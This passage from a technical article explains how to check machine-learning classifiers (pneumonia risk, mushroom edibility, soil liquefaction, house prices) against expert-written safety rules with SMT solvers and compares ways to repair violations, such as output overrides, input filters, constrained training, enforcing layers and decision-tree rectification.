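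Recording each patient's treatment as an attribute would reveal the cause but not solve the problem. The records contain few people with asthma who went without intensive care, so a model could not reliably estimate their risk. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing or randomising patients' care just to collect better data is usually unethical. The correction therefore has to come from medical knowledge.

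A test set from the same hospitals does not expose the problem, because the pattern holds there too. Correcting the model may lower its measured accuracy. Some of the accuracy that Kumar's models lost under constraints may also have come from patterns that were true of the Christchurch records but unsafe to rely on elsewhere.

Whether the model is wrong also depends on its purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and the model's low predicted risk for patients with asthma is correct for that purpose. An expert who writes a rule should therefore state which decision it is for.

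### Where a rule comes from

The asthma rule could expose the problem because it came from medicine and not from the hospital records. A rule extracted from the training data can't do this. The mushroom data come with a well-known set of such rules, which Duch and his colleagues extracted from the records with the help of neural networks. The documentation from the UCI Machine Learning Repository offers them as a benchmark for other researchers. A mushroom counts as poisonous if it meets any of four conditions:

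| Condition | Poisonous records still missed after adding it |
|---|---|
| Any odour except almond, anise or none | 120 |
| Green spore print | 48 |
| No odour, scaly stalk below the ring, stalk above the ring not brown | 8 |
| White cap, growing among leaves | 0 |

Together these conditions classify every record correctly, so checking a model against them on those records is the same as measuring its accuracy. Their accuracy on the records doesn't prove that they are right about other mushrooms. The documentation mentions a replacement for the last condition, a white cap and growth in clusters, which works equally well. If a white mushroom grows alone among leaves and meets none of the other conditions, the original version labels it poisonous but the replacement labels it edible. No such mushroom can be in the data, because both versions classify every record correctly. If a solver returned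 this mushroom as a counterexample, we could not tell from the data whether the model or the rule was wrong.

The green-print condition is also on this list, but medical reports of poisoning by *Chlorophyllum molybdites* support it from outside the data, so it is an independent test of a model. A rule copied from the Audubon Society's 1981 field guide would be less independent, because the mushroom records come from that guide.

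Kumar's rules also differ in where they come from. The limits in his distance rule come from the Christchurch earthquake, which also supplied the training data. His shaking rule follows from the mechanics of soil, so it is a stronger check on the model. Oddly precise limits, like the 7.51 to 10.65 pregnancies in the doctor's diabetes rule, can be a sign that a program found them in data.

Labels can contain a rule too. The field guide sorts species into edible, poisonous, and of unknown edibility and not recommended, but the mushroom data merge the unknown species with the poisonous ones. "Poisonous" in these records therefore means "poisonous or not known to be safe". This cautious rule suits an app for people who pick mushrooms. But if a mycologist shows that one of the unknown species is edible and writes a rule that classifies it as edible, a model that has learned its labels perfectly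 will break the new rule because the label is outdated. The merged class would also mislead a hospital deciding whether to treat someone for poisoning, because the answer "poisonous" would not mean that the mushroom is known to contain a toxin.

### Checking the rules before the model

Before training a model, a developer can use a solver to check the list of rules itself, starting with the kind of contradiction described earlier. Here are two invented rules for pneumonia patients:

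- asthma → high risk
- age < 50 ∧ breathing rate < 28 → low risk

Each sounds reasonable by itself. To look for a conflict, the developer asks the solver for a patient who meets both premises:

```
(declare-const asthma Bool)
(declare-const age Real)
(declare-const breathing Real)
(assert (and (>= age 18) (<= age 106)))           ; input domain
(assert (and (>= breathing 8) (<= breathing 80)))
(assert asthma)                                   ; first premise
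(assert (and (< age 50) (< breathing 28)))        ; second premise
(check-sat)
```

The result is `sat`, with a patient such as a 30-year-old who has asthma and takes 20 breaths a minute. No model can satisfy both rules for this patient. The solver can't decide which rule should give way, so that is up to the experts. Sending home someone who needs intensive care is the worse error, so they would probably add an exception to the low-risk rule:

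age < 50 ∧ breathing rate < 28 ∧ ¬asthma → low risk

The same query for the new pair returns `unsat`. Deleting the low-risk rule would also remove the conflict, but then a model that admits everyone would pass.

Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three or more. Suppose a mushroom model has a third class, "uncertain". One rule forbids "edible" for a green spore print, another forbids "poisonous" for an almond smell, and another forbids "uncertain" when the record is complete. Any two of these rules are compatible, but together they forbid every class for a complete record with a green spore print and an almond smell. López, Labonne and Poletti (2021), in *Toward Formal Data Set Verification for Building Effective Machine Learning Models*, check datasets against lists of requirements. They require the whole list to be satisfiable, since otherwise no dataset could pass.

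Rules that compare two inputs can cause conflicts even when no premises overlap. For example, one rule might require "high risk" (a score above zero) for breathing rates from 40 to 60, and another "low risk" (a score of zero or less) for rates above 70, because its author assumes such readings are sensor errors. If a third rule, a monotonicity rule, forbids the score to fall as breathing gets faster, no model can satisfy all three. A patient with a rate of 50 must score above zero, and the same patient with a rate of 75 must score at least as high, but the second rule requires a score of zero or less. To catch this conflict, the query needs to include two inputs and replace the model's score for each with an unknown.

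The developer should also check whether one rule implies another. If two rules have the same conclusion, the solver can search for a permitted input that meets the narrower premise but not the broader one. If there is none, the narrower rule is redundant. Kumar's most constrained model satisfied three of the four rules, but one of those, the flat-ground rule, follows from another, the distance rule, and should not count as a separate success.

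The next step is to compare the rules with the labelled records. For the mushroom rule, a simple database search for edible records with a green print is enough. López and colleagues at Airbus use a more general tool, which translates the whole dataset into a formula and has Z3 check it against requirements written in SMT-LIB. They acknowledge that small programs could check most of their examples, but a common language lets the user add any requirement to the list. In tests with up to about 120 records, the checks took a fraction of a second. Z3 could not decide one requirement, that the examples cover the whole input space.

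They also require that no two records have identical attributes but different labels. In the mushroom data, such a pair would suggest a wrong label or a missing attribute. Among pneumonia patients, it would be normal, since one of two similar patients may die while the other survives.

López and colleagues also give an example from property sales, where the expert knowledge is that a building can't be both a house and an apartment. Their formula is broader than this statement because it forbids the house and apartment columns from having the same value. It therefore also rejects a record with "no" in both, such as one for a shop.

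Records that contradict a rule can be correct. Bride and colleagues describe a training mode in which Silas removes such records automatically. This makes sense for the recalled cars, whose labels may predate the recall. But if a developer used this mode to enforce "asthma → dies" on the pneumonia data, it would delete the records of every patient with asthma who survived. The remaining data would suggest that pneumonia always kills people with asthma.

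### Hazards that no rule mentions

A safe model must meet every rule in a consistent, well-founded list, but a model that meets them all may still have a dangerous fault that nobody thought to forbid.

The researchers on the pneumonia project chose logistic regression over neural networks because people can read its weights. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in the networks, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received special care, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression was less accurate, however. On one dataset, it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 77% of the time, compared with 86% for the neural network.

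Results from the later additive model suggest the caution was justified. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a meeting abstract, adds that the old networks had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew about these patterns at the time, because the rule-learning method had not produced rules for them. Checking the networks against the asthma rule alone would have missed them.

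A list with several rules can also leave most inputs uncovered. Three of Kumar's rules determine the class for certain sites. The groundwater rule covers 1.05 of the 5.68 metres in the permitted range of depths, or 18% of the input domain. The distance rule covers another 2%, including the flat-ground sites. Only the shaking rule applies to the remaining 80%. None of the four rules requires a prediction of spreading, so the list offers no protection against a model that predicts no spreading at a dangerous site. Kumar notes that a practical list would be richer and might include soil tests and the earthquake's magnitude and duration.

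One way to find missing rules is to ask an expert whether each attribute should raise or lower the risk. This is quite feasible for the 46 attributes in the pneumonia data. But rules like the one about odourless mushrooms with green prints concern pairs of attributes, and 46 attributes form 1,035 pairs.

A hazard analysis starts from the harm instead. Engineers work out which events could lead to it and assign a safeguard to each. Some of the safeguards are requirements on the classifier, which they can write as assertions. For a mushroom app, part of the analysis might look like this:

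| How a user could come to harm | Safeguard | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model clears an odourless mushroom with a green print | No odour ∧ green print → poisonous | Solver |
| The user skips the spore print | Print missing → never edible | Solver, with a variable for missing values |
| The user takes a pale green print for a white one | The app shows colour samples | Trials with users |
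| The species is not among the 23 in the data | A mycologist examines the mushroom | Review of the procedure |

Each event needs at least one safeguard. A rule that matches no event in the table is either unnecessary or a sign that the analysis is incomplete. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani base their case for formal checks on this kind of link. If engineers can trace a safety requirement to a property of the model's inputs and outputs, a successful check can support the argument that the system is safe. But the check applies only to its own row of the table, so a proof of the green-print rule does not help a user who enters the wrong colour.

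### Aviation standards

Guidelines for aviation software already describe how companies may use formal methods, such as solver proofs, to verify safety-critical programs. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani mention two practical obstacles: limited computing power and the difficulty of qualifying a complex verification tool, which means showing that the tool itself is reliable enough. Qualification matters because verifiers can give wrong answers, as neural-network verifiers did in the 2026 competition.

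Official texts on learned components are more recent. In 2025 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. Checks of safety rules would fit most naturally under AI assurance.

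SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organisations, have also been working on a joint standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), for a meeting of the US aviation regulator, gives June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's call for comments on the draft, *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), describes it in the title as a process standard for development and certification. Such a standard concerns how a company develops its product as well as how the product performs, so a company that relies on a proof should expect to explain where the rule came from and which hazard it addresses.

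## What can be done once a violation is found?

Suppose the experts have looked at a counterexample and decided that the model is wrong, not the rule. The developer can put a small program around the model, send the dangerous inputs elsewhere, train a new model that has to respect the rule, or edit the trained model directly. These remedies differ in what they guarantee and what they cost:

| Remedy | Is the rule certain to hold afterwards? | Main cost |
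|---|---|---|
| Override the answer where the premise holds | Yes, for a single if-then rule | The model stays wrong just outside the premise |
| Block inputs from regions with violations | Yes, if the search for these regions finishes | Many solver calls, and some harmless inputs get no answer |
| Build the rule into every tree during training | Yes, with two classes | Retraining without the records that contradict the rule |
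| Train with monotone constraints | Only if it is a monotonicity rule | Often accuracy |
| Penalise rule-breaking during training | No | Retraining, and another check |
| Add an enforcing layer to a network | Yes, for the kinds of rule the layer supports | A little computing time per answer |
| Edit the trained trees | Yes, with two classes | Sometimes a larger model |

### Overriding the answer

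The cheapest remedy is a wrapper, a few lines of code that return the hazardous class whenever the premise holds and otherwise pass on the model's answer. For the mushroom rule, the wrapped model g is:

```
g(x) = poisonous   if odour = none and spore print = green
g(x) = f(x)        otherwise
```

Any permitted mushroom that meets the premise gets the answer "poisonous" from the first line, so no input can violate the rule. This is true whatever f is, so the wrapper works for any classifier, including an online service that nobody can inspect and a model too large for a solver. If the app also displays a probability, the wrapper has to replace that too, or users could see "poisonous" next to a 30% probability of poison.

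Checking the model is still useful even though two lines of code can make the rule true. One reason is that a violation suggests the model may also be wrong on nearby inputs, where the wrapper doesn't change its output. Kumar's 5-metre groundwater limit includes a safety margin, so spreading is unlikely at 4.5 metres too, but an override at 5 metres doesn't correct any errors at 4.5. For the mushrooms, checking the broader rule, "green spore print → poisonous", shows whether the model also classifies green-spored specimens with a smell as edible.

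The wrapper can also create a sudden jump at the edge of the premise. At the site where Kumar's model broke the groundwater rule by predicting a 91% probability of spreading, depth hardly affected the score. If the score stays about the same at shallower depths, the wrapped model predicts no spreading at 5.001 metres and a 91% probability at 4.999 metres, so a surveying error of two millimetres would reverse the answer.

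The order of override lines matters when two premises overlap and their rules require different classes. The program then returns the class in whichever line comes first, without warning. The solver query for conflicting rules, described earlier, finds such overlaps in advance.

A wrapper cannot enforce a monotonicity rule by checking a single input, because the rule compares scores across inputs. To ensure that stronger shaking never lowers the score, the wrapper would have to run the model on the same site at the given level of shaking and every weaker one, then return the highest score. For a tree ensemble, one value from each interval between thresholds is enough, but that can still mean hundreds of runs per answer.

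### Blocking the inputs that cause violations

Some rules forbid certain answers without specifying the correct one. In a study of house prices by Sato and colleagues, one rule requires every predicted price to be above 50,000. An override could replace a lower prediction with 50,001, but that would not be a sensible estimate. Sato and colleagues instead put a filter in front of the model to send risky inputs to separate software, which might use another method or return no prediction.

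To build the filter, the developer has to know where all the violations are. Collecting them one at a time is hopeless when the attributes are numbers, because each counterexample has a huge number of near copies. Sato and colleagues therefore enclose them in boxes:

1. The solver finds a counterexample, and a box starts as that single point.
2. The method looks at a strip next to the box, along one attribute and in one direction. The strip's width is a hundredth of the attribute's range. If the solver finds a violation in the strip, the box expands to include all of it. If not, the method records the strip as clean.
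3. It repeats this in both directions for every attribute, until a full round adds nothing. A strip that was clean in one round can contain a violation in the next, because the box has meanwhile grown along other attributes. The box then absorbs the strip, including the clean part.
4. If the box fills at least 10% of the input domain, the method cuts it along the faces of a clean part and discards any outer piece in which the solver finds no violation. With seven attributes, a clean part has 14 faces, and the result depends on the order of the cuts. The method tries ten random orders and keeps the one that leaves the smallest volume.
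5. The solver looks for another counterexample outside the boxes found so far. If there is one, the method starts a new box there. If there is none, it stops.

When the method stops, its last query has proved that no violation lies outside the boxes, so a filter that blocks every input inside them blocks every violation.

The case study used the house-price ensemble of 100 shallow trees mentioned earlier, whose attributes include the size of the living room and the number of bedrooms. Two of the three rules failed:

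| Rule | Result | Solver calls | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room of 7,000 or more → price at least 500,000 | Violated, one box | 822 | 18 minutes |
| Price above 50,000 | Violated, two boxes | 1,097 | 12 minutes |
| Price below 10 million | Proved | 1 | 1.5 seconds |

Cutting the box for the living-room rule left five smaller boxes that together have 74% of the original box's volume. The two boxes for the 50,000 rule were too small to trigger any cuts.

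The filter also blocks harmless houses. The living-room rule applies only from 7,000 upwards, but its box starts at 6,977. One of the cuts is at 7,110, which suggests that the search moved in steps of 133. The lowest strip, from 6,977 to 7,110, contained violations above 7,000, so the box includes the whole strip. A developer can easily avoid blocking the houses below 7,000 by having the filter test the premise as well, since a house outside the premise can't violate the rule. But the box also includes harmless houses inside the premise, because a box with violations in two opposite corners must contain everything between them.

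Narrower strips follow the violations more closely but need more solver calls. Sato and colleagues tried strips five times as wide, with fewer cuts, on the 50,000 rule. For an ensemble of 130 trees, this reduced the time from 54 to 33 minutes but more than tripled the blocked volume. A search that runs out of time still locates some violations, and the developer can use those inputs as extra training data, but a filter built from an unfinished search may let violations through.

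The alternative is a "policing function", which runs the model, checks its output against the rule and intervenes only if the output breaks it. This never blocks a harmless input and needs no solver. Sato and colleagues prefer the filter because it acts before the model runs, which suits systems that have to react quickly. That advantage seems small for tree ensembles, which usually run very fast, so I expect the output check to be better for most single-input rules.

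### Building the rule into the training

Silas, the tool that checked the recalled-car rule, can also train a forest that satisfies it. Bride and colleagues call this Enforcement Learning. Silas first removes every record that contradicts the rule, in this case every recalled car labelled "good buy". It then builds the rule into the top of each tree. Each tree first checks whether the car has the recalled make, model and year. If it does, the tree classifies the car as a "bad buy"; otherwise, an ordinary tree grown from the remaining records classifies it.

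Removing the records would not be enough by itself. The remaining data might contain few recalled cars or none, and a tree would still classify them, perhaps the same way as similar cars from other years. The question at the top of each tree guarantees that every tree rejects every recalled car, so with two classes the forest must reject them too.

For recalled cars, such a forest gives the same answers as a wrapper. It differs from the wrapper on other cars, because the removed records no longer influence their predictions. This may be an improvement if the fault also affects cars from the year before, but it distorts what the model learns if the removed records were correct, as in the asthma example.

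With **monotone constraints**, the training program rejects any tree whose score would move in the wrong direction as a chosen attribute increases, so the trained classifier always satisfies a rule like the one about shaking.

Such constraints can't express a threshold or a conjunction, because they limit how the score changes, not how high it is. A model that gives every site a score of +1 satisfies every monotone constraint, because its score never moves in the wrong direction, yet it predicts spreading where groundwater is 6 metres deep. Similarly, a model that gives every mushroom a score of −1 satisfies them all but breaks the mushroom rule. A developer could lower all of a monotone model's scores by the same amount until the groundwater rule holds, but this would also change the answers for sites the rule doesn't cover.

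A lack of odour usually makes a mushroom less likely to be poisonous, but under the mushroom rule it must not lead the classifier to label one with a green spore print as edible. A monotone constraint applies to an attribute everywhere, so it can't make an exception for one spore colour. Kumar's constrained models also lost accuracy.

Some methods for monotone classification need training data that are also monotone. The survey *Monotonic classification* (2018) describes methods that relabel records to make the data monotone. One makes the fewest possible changes by keeping the largest set of records that don't contradict one another and relabeling the rest. These changes may still be wrong, because two records can contradict each other even when both labels are correct. For example, a low-risk patient may die while a high-risk patient survives.

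### Penalties and enforcing layers for neural networks

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors on the training data. The simplest way to include a rule is to add a penalty for breaking it:

loss = error on the data + λ · average of max(0, −s(x)) over sample inputs that meet the premise

For the mushroom rule, the penalty is zero when all the sampled scores are positive and grows as they fall below zero. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

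A penalty does not guarantee that the trained network obeys the rules, as *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) also points out. Suppose a change to the weights reduces the error on the data by 0.05 and increases the penalty term by 0.01. The total loss falls, so training favours the change even though it makes the violations worse. A larger penalty weight λ makes such changes less likely. But even a penalty of zero shows only that no sampled input has a negative score, so a verifier must still check the network.

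An enforcing layer corrects violations in the network's output each time the network runs. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer that checks whether the input meets a rule's premise and whether the network's ranking of the classes satisfies the conclusion. If the ranking breaks the rule, the layer rearranges it.

For example, the ACAS Xu rule about an intruder directly ahead forbids "clear of conflict" but doesn't specify which turn to make. If the network ranks "clear of conflict" first and "weak left" second, the layer can swap them. The layer changes the original order as little as possible and keeps the network's first choice whenever a permitted ranking puts it first, so the correction can lower accuracy only where the correct label itself breaks the rule.

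Leino and colleagues report that the layer added between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds per run on three benchmarks. The extra time depends on the rules and the number of classes, not on the size of the network, so the method also suits networks too large to verify. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu rules fit the layer's format, but the other limits the value of a score instead of the order of the classes. Monotonicity rules don't fit either, because the layer processes only one input at a time.

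For a two-class rule such as the mushroom rule, the layer does the same as a wrapper. But a developer can also include the layer during training, so the network learns with the correction in place and may need it less often.

Several newer layers can limit the values of the outputs. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* describes one called HardNet, which moves an output that breaks a linear limit back to the permitted region. The limits may vary with the input, but they must be compatible, and there can't be more of them than the network has outputs. Suppose the score for "poisonous" must be at least as high as the score for "edible", and the network outputs 0.3 for "poisonous" and 0.7 for "edible". The nearest permitted pair is 0.5 and 0.5, but the software might resolve this tie as "edible". The developer can prevent this by requiring the "poisonous" score to be higher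 by a small margin.

*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) takes a weighted average of the outputs of two networks, one trained for the task and one designed to be safe. Suppose the task network gives a score of −1, the safe one gives +1, and the rule requires at least 0.2. The safe network must then have a weight of at least 60%, since 0.4 · (−1) + 0.6 · 1 = 0.2. The calculation requires no repeated search, so it adds little time.

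*Casper* (2026) deals with networks that give several answers at once, such as the shape, colour and size of an object in an image. In a mushroom app that gives both a species and a class, such as edible, a layer that enforces safety rules could ensure that the app never identifies a mushroom as *Chlorophyllum molybdites* and also calls it edible. The app would still be wrong if it mistook the mushroom for another species.

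*CAffNet* (2026), which builds linear limits into a network's architecture, warns that its guarantee covers only the limits specified, and only if they can be met. The guarantee doesn't show that the list of limits is complete or that conditions in use match those in training, so the paper also recommends independent validation and monitoring. The same warning applies to all these layers.

### Editing the trained trees

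A decision tree can be corrected without retraining, by a method called rectification. Take a tree with one question:

```
No odour?
  yes: edible
  no:  poisonous
```

The first leaf breaks the mushroom rule. Rectification replaces it with a question about the rest of the premise:

```
No odour?
  yes: Green spore print?
         yes: poisonous
         no:  edible
  no:  poisonous
```

*Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure for correcting a decision tree. For each branch, the program checks whether the leaf contradicts the rule and whether an input on that branch could meet the rule's premise. If both are true, it replaces the leaf with a short chain of tests for the remaining conditions of the premise. Inputs that meet all of them get the class the rule requires, and the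 rest keep their old class. To correct a random forest in which each tree casts one vote, the program does this for every tree, so all the trees vote for the required class whenever the premise holds.

The time this takes and the size of the result are at most proportional to the size of the forest times the size of the rule. The program can then simplify the trees by removing questions whose answers are already known and questions that lead to the same result either way. The documentation of PyXAI, a Python library that implements the method, gives the number of nodes (questions and leaves) at each stage:

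| Model | Before | After adding the rule | After simplifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loan tree | 11 | 17 | 7 |
| Forest of 100 trees predicting reoffending | 89,814 | 290,854 | 60,176 |

PyXAI's *Rectification for Decision Trees* includes a decision tree for loan applications. A new rule rejects every applicant with an income of at most $30,000, so all the tree's earlier tests for these applicants become unnecessary.

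PyXAI's *Rectification for Random Forests* uses a rule that requires a random forest to predict reoffending for certain people with no earlier offences. The rule makes little sense except as a demonstration, but the library still enforced it.

Rectification and the wrapper give the same answers. *Rectifying Mono-Label Boolean Classifiers* (Coste-Marquis and Marquis, 2022) proves that with two classes there is only one way to make a classifier follow a consistent set of rules while leaving all its other answers alone. The advantage of rectification is that the rule becomes part of the model, so nobody can accidentally deploy the model without it, and tools that explain the model's answers take it into account.

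Their own example shows how little such a minimal change may achieve. A bank's model grants loans to people with high incomes who have not repaid an earlier loan, and to people with low incomes who have debts. An employee adds two rules:

- low income ∧ no debts → grant
- no earlier loan repaid → refuse

The corrected model grants a loan only to people with low incomes who have repaid an earlier one. It still wrongly refuses people with high incomes who have repaid a loan, because the original model made that error and no rule covers them.

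The two rules also conflict for a customer with a low income, no debts and no repaid loan. Rectification then keeps the model's original answer, which here is a refusal. A wrapper would follow whichever rule came first, and the self-correcting layer of Leino and colleagues would give no answer. Giving no answer is probably the best of the three for a safety rule, provided a person then takes over.

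Correcting a model needn't make it less accurate. Audemard and colleagues rectified random forests with rules that a program had extracted from the training data, and performance improved on 12 of 13 datasets, usually slightly. Since these rules came from the data and not from experts, the result is little evidence of what happens when rules contradict the data.

PyXAI's *Rectification for Boosted Trees* says that the library does not yet support boosted models. But a developer can enforce a single if-then rule by adding a tree that outputs a large enough positive number where the premise holds and 0 elsewhere. In the earlier ensemble that broke the mushroom rule, the lowest score under the premise was −0.1, so adding 0.2 there would be enough. For a large ensemble, a developer can calculate a safe value from the sum of the trees' lowest outputs.

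### Checking again after a repair

After a repair, the developer should recheck every rule, including those the model satisfied before. Retraining in particular can change any of the model's answers. Sato and colleagues warn that training on counterexamples may remove one fault and introduce another, and that developers have little control over this. Leino and colleagues add that the cycle of training and verifying may never end, and that retraining a large network each time takes too much computation.

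Starting each round with the counterexamples from earlier rounds saves time. Running the new model on them takes almost no time, and if it still fails on one, the solver doesn't need to check that rule. If it passes on all of them, the solver checks every rule, and the developer uses a test set to measure how the repair has affected accuracy. The developer should also decide in advance how many rounds to allow. If a simple if-then rule still fails after the last round, an override can enforce it.

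The solver should check the model together with its override, since that is what people will use. An override is an if-then-else, so it fits easily into the formula. For the three-tree mushroom ensemble, it could look like this:

```
(define-fun repaired () Real
  (ite (and odour_none print_green) 2.2 (+ t1 t2 t3)))
```

An override for one if-then rule can break another only if the two rules have overlapping premises and require different classes. If the solver has ruled out such conflicts, the developer can add all the overrides in any order. Overrides can still break rules that compare two inputs.

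Suppose a model for pneumonia patients satisfies the rule that faster breathing never lowers the risk score. It gives a patient a score of −0.5 at 50 breaths per minute and −0.2 at 65. Another rule requires "high risk" for rates from 40 to 60, so the developer adds an override that raises any score below 0.1 in that range to 0.1. The patient now scores 0.1 at 50 breaths and −0.2 at 65, so the repaired model breaks the monotonicity rule. If the experts agree to extend the override to all rates of 40 or more, both rules hold.
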